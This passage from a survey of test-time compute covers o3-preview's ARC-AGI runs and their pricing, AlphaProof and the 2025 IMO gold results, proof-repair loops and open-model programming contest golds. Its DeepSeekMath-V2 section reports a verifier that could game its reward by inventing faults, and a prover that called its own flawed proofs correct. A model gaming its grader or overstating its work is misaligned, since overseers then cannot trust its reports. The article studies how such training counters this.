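How the larger run could have gained its extra 12 points depends on how the answers were selected. In a vote, the right answer has to be among the two most common, so more samples mainly help when it is already one of the model's most likely answers. Suppose that 20% of samples are right and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10%. Six samples will contain no right answer about 26% of the time, while a vote among 1,024 will practically always select it. If a judge model chose the answers, the larger run could also have gained from right answers that appeared only once or twice in a thousand samples. Voting suits ARC quite well because different mistakes produce different grids, which splits the wrong votes unless many samples are based on the same misreading of the rule.

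Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens per task to a search over an enormous number of paths, including backtracking. The token counts suggest that repeated sampling is a simpler explanation, since 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each total 57 million. Any backtracking took place within individual samples, which on average were no longer in the expensive run than in the cheap one.

### Three prices for the same tokens

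ARC Prize has priced these runs in three ways, and the table gives the cost per semi-private task under each. The March 2025 figures are calculated from the token counts and the rate ARC Prize applied to the public tasks at the time.

| Date | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025, o1-pro prices | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
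| December 2025, o3-pro prices | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger runs. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted that the smaller run on the public tasks had cost $6,677 and that the page said only that the larger one used roughly 172 times the compute. Multiplying the smaller semi-private run's $2,012 by 172 gives about $346,000 for 100 tasks, the figure used in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025).

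In March 2025 OpenAI still had no public price for o3, and ARC Prize switched to basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computation used, though still a proxy, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The widely repeated estimate of $30,000 per task, found for example in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, comes from this switch. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell to $4,560.

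Each estimate multiplies the same number of tokens by some model's retail price, and none shows what OpenAI actually spent. The $30,000 figure may well be too high. It applies o1-pro's price to a total that already included all 1,024 samples, so if that price was high because it covered extra sampling behind each billed token, some of the work was counted twice. The ratio between the two semi-private runs is more reliable than any dollar figure because it doesn't depend on the price. ARC Prize's page still lists the smaller public run at $66,772, apparently at the old o1-pro rate. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $8,900.

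### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that, on the same 100 semi-private tasks, the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to about 60%, still well below the 75.7% that o3-preview reached with six samples. At high effort it answered only 37 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first.

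The released model's smaller number of samples probably explains only a little of the drop. ARC Prize normally makes two independent runs per task, one for each guess, so the released model had two samples per task, while o3-preview had at least six. Extending the trend between the two preview runs back from six samples to two gives a score of about 73%. The first few samples usually help more than later ones, so the true figure could be lower, but the curve would have to be much steeper to reach the released model's 53%.

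Shorter reasoning may explain more of the released o3's lower score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer as much computation as o3-preview had. Moving the released model from low to medium effort raised its score by 12 points, the same gain that o3-preview got from 170 times as many samples. ARC Prize published prices for these effort settings only on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where medium cost about twice as much as low. If the ratio was similar on ARC-AGI-1, longer reasoning was a far cheaper way to gain 12 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of longer reasoning, because a model at 41% has more easy tasks left to solve than one at 76%.

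Training is another possible cause. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set, but said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The rules allowed such training, since the public training tasks exist to teach solvers the format and the basic concepts. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it published the December scores, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training contributed. Indirect exposure can also make a model familiar with the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues later noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's colour names for the digits in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They could not measure how much this familiarity helped.

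The released o3 was also a different model, able to read images and tuned for chat and other products. These changes came together, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the difference of about 23 points. OpenAI did not sell the combination of model and computing budget for which it had announced a score of 87.5%.

### Real adaptation or costly trial and error

Chollet, who had designed the benchmark partly to expose the weaknesses of systems like these, called the December result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier language models could only retrieve and apply procedures they had learned in training, while o3 could recombine them to solve a new task. He wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". Greenblatt's experiment supports this. GPT-4o scored 43% with 2,048 programs per task, even though the programs could be tested on the task's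 examples, while o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples. The comparison is imperfect because o3-preview had trained on ARC tasks and wrote very long samples.

Chollet also thought that o3 was far from general intelligence. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that are easy for people. ARC Prize had paid people only about $5 per task. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large budget; the released version scored less than 3%. Chollet and Knoop kept this mixed view in their 2026 report. They credit reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They treat the remaining gap in accuracy mainly as an engineering problem, but argue that closing the gap in efficiency will take new scientific ideas.

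Pfister and Jud disagreed that the score was a sign of intelligence. They argued that every ARC rule combines a small set of known operations, and that a solver can check a candidate rule on the examples before submitting anything. They concluded that the benchmark rewards "massive trialling", which is useless when a wrong attempt has consequences, as when pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. This description fits Greenblatt's method well but o3-preview less well, because six samples are hardly massive trialling unless most of the trying happened inside each one. Pfister and Jud also relied on Chollet's description of o3 as a search through possible programs, which he had presented as speculation.

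Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, objected to the amount of work involved. Ord calculated that o3-preview wrote about 137 pages per attempt in the larger run. Across all attempts, that came to 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes, and Ord concluded that the model's approach was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle". The objection applies less strongly to the smaller run, though six attempts of that length would still fill about 800 pages.

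Mitchell had at first called the method brute force but later preferred "heuristic search", because a trained model guides each attempt. Mitchell's main concern was whether correct answers came from the general ideas that the puzzles were meant to test. Mitchell and others tested this on the released o3 and two other models (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They used 480 simpler puzzles, each built around one concept, and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. With text input and medium effort, o3 got 77% of the grids right on the first attempt, compared with 73% for people. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size,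 broke ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removed the first two.

These results show that accuracy can overstate how well a model has understood a puzzle. When the same puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated it instead. Without programming tools, o3's score fell to 6%, but a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the right idea. Beger and colleagues did not test o3-preview, so neither finding settles the argument about it.

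### Why ARC Prize plots scores against cost

ARC Prize argued for reporting efficiency when it tested o1-preview in September 2024, three months before the o3 announcement. It wrote that with variable computation there is "no objective way to report a single benchmark score". It argued that a system can look intelligent by eventually getting the right answer, but not if it needs a hundred guesses first. In the o3 runs, the same model scored either 75.7% or 87.5% depending on how much the tester was prepared to spend. From then on, ARC Prize required a measure of efficiency alongside every score.

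ARC Prize now charts scores against cost per task, as its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. A line connects tests of the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see how quickly the gains shrink as reasoning effort increases. The chart leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail token prices and includes the tokens spent on failed samples.

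Retail prices are an imperfect measure, and ARC Prize called cost an initial proxy. The six-sample run qualified for first place on the public leaderboard in December 2024 because it cost about $2,000, below the $10,000 limit. At the o1-pro prices of the following March, the same run would have cost about $20,000. Prices can also fall without any improvement in reasoning. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per task, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of that saving to fewer parallel samples. ARC Prize has made efficiency part of the score in the newest version of the benchmark, which is interactive. It counts the actions a system takes to complete each level and compares them with a human baseline (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

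## Olympiad mathematics from days of formal search to hours of reasoning, 2024 and 2025

ARC puzzles and programming problems come with examples that a solver can use to test an answer before submitting it. Written proofs can't be tested this way, so an AI system that makes many attempts at a proof needs another way to recognise a good one. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems, and human graders award up to seven points for each. In 2024 Google DeepMind relied on the Lean proof checker and let its system run for days. In 2025 OpenAI and Google used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit, but neither company published how much computation this took. Other researchers then solved as many of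 the problems as the two companies had, using methods they described in detail.

### AlphaProof's search in Lean

A Lean user builds a proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of statements left to prove. Lean rejects invalid tactics, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. Its neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

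A tree search uses these outputs to decide which partial proofs to extend. At each state it follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from that state, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. π is the network's probability for the tactic, and c controls how much the search explores. Q equals γ^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a constant below 1, so a tactic that seems to lead to a short proof scores higher. The search begins with the tactics to which the network assigns a high probability. As n grows for those tactics, the second term of their score shrinks, and the search tries tactics it has neglected.

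Some tactics split a goal into parts, such as proving "P and Q" by proving P and Q separately. The search then prioritizes the part that looks harder, because proving the easier part doesn't help without a proof of the other.

To train the network, the team had a Gemini model translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. One problem can have many translations, and even a wrong translation is a statement to practise on. AlphaProof spent about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) trying to prove or disprove them. This training greatly reduced the compute needed for later search. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more steps.

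### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, so it learns nothing from a problem it cannot solve. For the hardest problems, the team used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a copy of AlphaProof on the target problem together with variants of it, many of them easier. A Gemini model writes the variants in Lean, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. More variants are then based on the most promising ones, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. Training continues until the copy proves the target or the budget runs out.

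Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
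| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget, 500 TPU-days per problem, is 360,000 times the smallest, two minutes on one chip. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase added four or five percentage points, similar to the gains from extra samples for AlphaCode and o3-preview. The smallest budget already produced more than half of the final score, which supports the quality view. The rest took far more compute, and at the largest budget the 258 IMO problems used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training run.

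In test-time training, unlike simple repeated sampling, successful attempts change the network, so the chance p of success can rise as the work goes on. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not fit this case because it assumes that p is the same for every attempt. It is hard to say how much this learning contributed, because the published scores for search alone stop at 12 TPU-hours, a hundredth of the smallest budget with test-time training.

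### Three days per problem at the 2024 olympiad

For the 2024 contest, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though their first day of attempts at the fifth failed. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, proved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. AlphaProof solved three of the others, each with two to three days of test-time training. These times explain why Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that one problem took minutes and the others up to three days. Hubert and colleagues do not state how many chips AlphaProof used, so the computation behind its three proofs is unknown.

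Four of the problems also asked for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, and a proof in Lean requires a definite statement. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro produce 500 candidate answers per problem and tuned it so that the right answer would very probably be among them, even if most were wrong. To select among the candidates, AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

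AlphaProof also proved the sixth problem, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. Including the geometry problem, the combined system earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### The two gold-level results of July 2025

Formal systems continued to improve after AlphaProof. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, and two other Lean systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. But the results that drew the most attention in July 2025 came from language models that used no proof checker. OpenAI and Google each announced that their models had completely solved the first five IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI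 to Reason Like Humans?* reports that only 26 of 630 contestants scored higher.

Google published its account in Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's account consists mainly of posts by its researchers Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, which the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces.

| | OpenAI | Google |
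|---|---|---|
| Time | two sessions of 4.5 hours | within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Reasoning | the model "thinks for hours" | "parallel thinking", with extra thinking time |
| Outside help | no tools, internet or retrieval of documents | a curated set of solved problems, and general hints |
| Grading | three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators |
| Number of attempts, tokens, cost | not disclosed | not disclosed |
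| How the submitted proof was chosen | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The time limit is a poor guide to total computation, because it restricts the length of each line of reasoning but not the number run in parallel. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce about 1.6 million tokens in a single line of reasoning during one session, and a thousand such lines in parallel would produce about 1.6 billion. Either would satisfy the rules as both companies describe them.

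Google's phrase "parallel thinking" means the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart do not say how many solutions. Wei attributed OpenAI's result to progress in reinforcement learning and in "test-time compute scaling", or using more inference compute. Brown said the model thought more efficiently than earlier ones, but gave no figures. He added that there was still a lot of room to increase the computation.

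OpenAI's model submitted nothing for the sixth problem. Wei said, without describing the setup, that the model "knew" it had no correct solution. The olympiad does not penalise wrong proofs and sometimes gives partial credit, so a contestant who only wanted points would have submitted something. Some check, inside the model or around it, must have rejected whatever the model had produced. A developer would need the same kind of check to select one proof from many, though this does not show that OpenAI did so.

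Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google entered officially and OpenAI did not. The IMO certified that Google's submitted answers were complete and correct, but Google's announcement notes that the review did not cover the system or process behind them. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said, according to The Decoder, that a version of Deep Think without the olympiad material and instructions reached the same score. Those hints were therefore probably not decisive, but how much inference compute the system used remains unknown. Tao, who thought that changes in format could turn a weak team into a gold-medal one, declined to comment on any result whose method its developers had not disclosed in advance.

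### Thirty-two proofs and a knockout tournament

Public models of the time did much worse, even with some selection. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on the 2025 IMO problems shortly after the contest. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged a knockout tournament between them. Two human graders graded the winning proof. Each model went through this procedure four times, and the table gives the average score and cost of one run through all six problems.

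| Model | Points out of 42 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

A bronze medal required 19 points. No model scored on the sixth problem, and only Grok 4 scored on the second, earning a fraction of a point. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so it could in principle have seen the problems in training. Its run cost about $9 per problem, or 28 cents per proof. Some prices of this kind cover much less than the full search. For example, Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, on the 2026 olympiad, reports the best score from several attempts but only the cost of the best run.

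Even these low scores depended heavily on selection. One of the graders looked briefly through some of the 32 proofs that the tournament chose from and found many of them very weak. The grader estimated that without the tournament, scores would probably have been below 10%, or about four points. This informal estimate, based on a partial reading, suggests that selection at least tripled the scores of the two best models.

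The tournament was also an imperfect selector. As in Guan and Du's tournaments, a single misjudgement can eliminate the only correct proof, and with 32 entrants that proof has to win five matches instead of three. A tournament also only chooses among the proofs it receives and does not repair one that is nearly correct.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that available models already had much of what these problems required, and that Deep Think's olympiad result simply realised this potential. Huang and Yang tested a similar idea with a method that repairs proofs.

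### Solve, criticise and repair

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used public models without any further training. A run with Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of finding the answer.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
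3. The same model, now with a strict grader's instructions, checks every step and lists the faults. It labels each one a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. The model may then review the list and delete complaints that are themselves mistaken. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the list and returns to step 3.

The run ends in acceptance if the solution passes all five checks, and in rejection if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

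The second step is there because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens to think about one request. Huang and Yang observed that it almost always used them all on the first draft, and they judged the overall quality of those drafts to be "pretty low". Each later step has its own limit, so part of what the loop provides is longer serial reasoning.

The rule of five checks guards against a verifier that sometimes misses errors. If a single check overlooks a particular flaw 20% of the time and the checks are independent, all five overlook it only 0.03% of the time. But the rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each check raises a false alarm 10% of the time, a correct proof passes all five only 59% of the time. The protection also depends on the checks being independent. If the model consistently fails to recognize a flaw, five checks are no more likely to catch it than one.

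The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Gemini had scored zero on two of the six in all four of MathArena's runs, so the loop must have solved at least one problem that Gemini had failed across 128 proofs and four tournaments. The tournaments may have eliminated a correct proof, but it seems more likely that repair produced a correct proof where sampling had not.

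The compute budgets in this comparison are far from equal. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure "some number of times", in parallel or one after another, and give neither the number nor the cost. An accepted solution takes at least seven requests (a draft, a revision and five checks), which with Gemini can use up to about 230,000 thinking tokens. If one run in ten succeeded, the compute used to solve a problem would also include nine failed runs, which probably took longer.

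There is better evidence that the loop works on problems its designers had not seen. MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students held after the code was public. The loop scored 94.5% and would have ranked third among 434 participants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd.

This success seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models tend to copy their earlier answers when asked to try again. The feedback may explain the difference. In their experiment the model mostly saw only its old answers, whereas Huang and Yang's model received a list of specific faults, written under a different set of instructions. If that is the reason, a model can usefully criticize its own work, as long as it does so as a separate task.

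### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the checker

Huang and Yang prompted a model to act as their verifier, while Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the resulting model in November 2025.

The team began with 17,503 contest problems that required proofs. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to describe the faults in a proof and then give a grade, and its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's.

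A verifier could earn full marks under this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing its faults. So the team trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in a report existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to score well with it.

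The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked an earlier version to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well as good proofs, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the assessment:

| The proof | The model's assessment of it | Reward |
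|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1.00 |
| correct | fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| fatally flawed | fatally flawed, naming real faults | 0.24 |
| fatally flawed | correct | 0 |

A model that produces a bad proof gets some reward only if it admits the failure. The surest way to a high reward is to find and fix any faults before finishing.

For the hardest contest problems, the team used the model in a large search. The model first writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing a report for each check. In every round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average grades and selects eight reports on each, preferably ones that found faults. It then writes one revised proof for each report, or 512 in total. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 checks, a full search takes about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks for one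 problem. The standard is demanding, since even if each check had only a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about 0.1% of the time, again assuming independence.

Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90.

Shao and colleagues did not publish a one-pass score for those contests, so the search's contribution is unknown. They note that a single attempt, limited to 128,000 tokens, often fails to produce a rigorous proof on problems of IMO difficulty. Their nearest comparison uses 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 olympiad, with 32 separate attempts at each problem and up to seven revisions. The average final proof became substantially better as the number of revisions rose, and the proof that the model rated highest was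 significantly better than the average. However, the grades came from the team's own verifier, which had also been used to reward the model in training, so they are weaker evidence than the experts' marks.

### Search or skill

Without any loop, the public models of mid-2025 would have kept perhaps a tenth of the points at the IMO, if the grader's estimate is right. At the easier university contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept well over half. The harder the problems, the more the score depended on the procedure around the single attempt. OpenAI and Google did not report what their systems achieve in one attempt, so the public cannot tell how much their scores depended on such a procedure.

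The loops can be read as a form of search. The model's weights don't change between rounds, most of its proofs are bad, and the system succeeds because it has enough compute to keep going until one passes. A search with thousands of proofs per problem looks a lot like AlphaCode with a different filter. On this reading, a gold-level score shows what a fairly unreliable prover can do with a lot of compute and a strict rule for stopping.

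The other reading is that these systems use skill rather than brute force, because the model checks proofs with its own mathematical judgement instead of relying on an external check, such as the tests for AlphaCode's programs or Lean for AlphaProof's proofs. Finding the one false step in a page of plausible argument is a large part of what mathematicians mean by competence, and DeepSeek had to train its model to do it. A student who rereads a draft, notices a gap and closes it is using the same kind of skill.

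The second reading fits the repairs better, because a revision that responds to a specific fault is more than another draw from the same distribution. The first fits the parallel part, in which dozens of proofs start independently and most fail. To measure how much each contributes, a researcher would have to spend as many tokens on independent proofs as the full loop uses, have the same verifier choose among them, and compare the results. MathArena's tournament is the closest to this test, but it used a different selector and probably a different budget.

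Even with all its rounds of checking and repair, DeepSeek's search did not solve the sixth problem of the 2025 olympiad, which the OpenAI and Google systems had also failed to solve.

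## Contest golds repeated with open models and known budgets, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Google also entered their 2025 systems in the two leading programming contests, and again published little about the computation behind the results. At the informatics olympiad (IOI), OpenAI's system scored 533.29 points out of 600. At the World Finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. By March 2026, researchers at NVIDIA had reached gold-medal scores on the same problems with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also published how many programs their models wrote.

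### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI combined several general-purpose reasoning models for the olympiad and trained none specially for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The best of these models had also produced OpenAI's gold-level result in mathematics that summer. Another model and a simple rule picked the programs to submit, a much lighter procedure than OpenAI had built for o1-ioi a year earlier.

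For the ICPC, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. That makes 20 submissions in total. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

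*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Google's use of a group of agents, each of which proposes a solution, runs code and tests, and then revises based on all the agents' attempts. Google's system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours.

The number of attempts cannot be inferred from the number of submissions, because twenty submissions could come from twenty programs or from a good selector choosing among twenty thousand. Rohaninejad wrote that OpenAI used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", which rules out hand-built clustering but not mass sampling. OpenAI did not disclose how many programs its models wrote or what they cost, and Google did not disclose the number of agents or rounds of revision. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but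 did not examine the system that produced them.

### GenCluster and its 195,000 programs

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, set out to win olympiad gold with an open-weight model under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI had released that year, and a procedure called GenCluster with four stages:

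1. **Generation.** The team split the six problems into their 39 subtasks and treated each as a separate problem. The model wrote K programs for each subtask, all independently.
2. **Clustering.** As with o1-ioi, the model wrote its own test inputs and the programs to check them. The team grouped the candidates that produced identical outputs on 100 such inputs.
3. **Tournament.** The program with the longest reasoning represented its cluster in ten matches against randomly drawn opponents. A judge model decided each match, and the number of wins determined the ranking. Unlike in a knockout, one bad verdict did not eliminate a correct program.
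4. **Submission.** The system began with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submitted one program from each of the top clusters in turn. It moved on once a subtask had full marks.

Gold at this olympiad required 438.3 points.

| Programs per subtask (K) | Programs in all | Score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,950 | 332.27 |
| 100 | 3,900 | 339.15 |
| 500 | 19,500 | 374.69 |
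| 1,000 | 39,000 | 418.07 |
| 5,000 | 195,000 | 446.75 |

Only the largest budget produced a gold-medal score, about eight points above the threshold. That score comes from a single run, while the others are averages over five runs, so a repeat might well have fallen short. Each program could use up to 120,000 tokens, so generation alone could have used up to about 23 billion. The tournament used additional tokens, with ten matches for each of several hundred clusters per subtask.

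Samadi and colleagues also calculated what the model would have scored if it could have submitted every program it generated. With 50 programs per subtask, it would have scored 335.45 points, hardly more than the system actually scored with 50. With 5,000, it would have scored 499.51, which is 53 points more than the system did. Picking submissions at random from the 5,000 gave 300.10 points, so GenCluster gained about three quarters of the points that perfect selection could have added, compared with a little over a quarter for the procedure used with o1-ioi.

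Simpler selection methods failed on this pool. Ranking clusters by size, as AlphaCode had done, scored 299.87, no better than chance, because correct programs for hard subtasks are too rare to form the largest cluster. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277.36. The same rule had given o3 a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used it to choose 50 submissions from 500 candidates per olympiad problem. How well long reasoning predicts a correct program may depend on the model, since some models may reason longest when they are lost.

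The tournament put the best available program in the top-ranked cluster for 17 of the 39 subtasks, and in the top 50 for 35 of them. But a problem's subtasks share its 50 submissions, so a program ranked fortieth may never be submitted.

The choice of model mattered as much as the procedure. Samadi and colleagues had three other open models generate the same number of programs, 5,000 per subtask, and none could have reached gold even with unlimited submissions. One of them, Qwen3-235B, beat the small gpt-oss-20b at low budgets but gained less from extra samples. The ranking of models after a few attempts can therefore differ from their ranking after thousands.

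### A loop that learns from the judge

GenCluster generated all its programs before the first submission, so the judge's verdicts could change only the order in which it submitted them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also used the verdicts to write later programs. Its model, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, so each attempt takes little compute.

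In each round, the model writes 40 candidate programs for a subtask, and the system submits a selection of them. The prompt for the next round contains the earlier submissions, their official verdicts, and ideas from other subtasks of the same problem that have already scored well. A subtask gets at most 50 rounds, or 2,000 programs.

The system scored 439.28 points in this way, one point above the gold threshold. Yang and colleagues add that 507.66 is achievable within 5,000 generations. At 40 programs a round, 5,000 generations would take 125 rounds, so the higher figure is better read as a measure of what the model can produce than as a contest score. The system passed 86 points within five rounds, or 200 programs, on a problem that required designing and tuning a heuristic. Such problems suit the method because each small improvement raises the score.

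The model wrote up to 1,000 programs for each ICPC problem, and the team submitted those that passed an initial filter. It solved 10 of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's total time for every wrong submission on a problem it eventually solves, so a problem accepted on the hundredth submission would add 33 hours of penalties in a five-hour contest. Penalties only separate teams that solved the same number of problems, and the fourth gold-medal team solved nine, so ten would still earn gold. But with this many submissions, the team relies mostly on the judge to find the correct program. OpenAI's result is much stronger in this respect, with 20 submissions for 12 problems.

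### The same search with a small and a large model

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for single attempts, mass sampling and a feedback loop, all with the same two models. The smaller, Nano-CC, is the same size as Nemotron-Cascade 2. The larger, Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. The team trained both on solutions that another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote for contest problems, and gave Nano-CC additional reinforcement learning. They kept the 2025 contest problems out of this training.

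Their loop, GenCorrect, gives the model the whole problem and lets it decide which subtask to attack. A round works as follows:

1. The model writes 200 programs in parallel.
2. The system picks ten that compile and differ from each other as much as possible. It does this before it sees any scores.
3. The judge returns the subtask scores for these ten.
4. The next prompt lists the best score so far on each subtask and includes four earlier programs, chosen partly to cover the remaining gaps.

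Five rounds use 1,000 programs and exactly 50 submissions per problem. Ficek and colleagues also report Score@k, a measure of coverage with partial credit. They take k programs per problem, keep the best result on each subtask and add up the points. Score@200 therefore assumes 200 submissions per problem, four times the real limit.

| Points at the 2025 olympiad, out of 600 | Small model before contest training | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
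|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (Score@1) | 130 | 291 | 304 |
| 200 attempts, all submitted (Score@200) | 272 | 461 | 505 |
| GenCorrect after one round | not reported | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect after five rounds | not reported | 468 | 502 |

Training can replace a lot of search. Before contest training, the small model scored 272 points with 200 attempts. After the training, it scored 291 with one attempt. The large model, before its own contest training, scored about 273 with one attempt, so at that stage the larger size helped about as much as giving the small model 200 attempts.

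The two finished models were almost equal on single attempts, 13 points apart, but with 200 attempts the difference was 44 points. More attempts help only on subtasks where a model sometimes succeeds, so two models with similar averages can gain very different amounts. Ultra-CC evidently had more subtasks of that kind.

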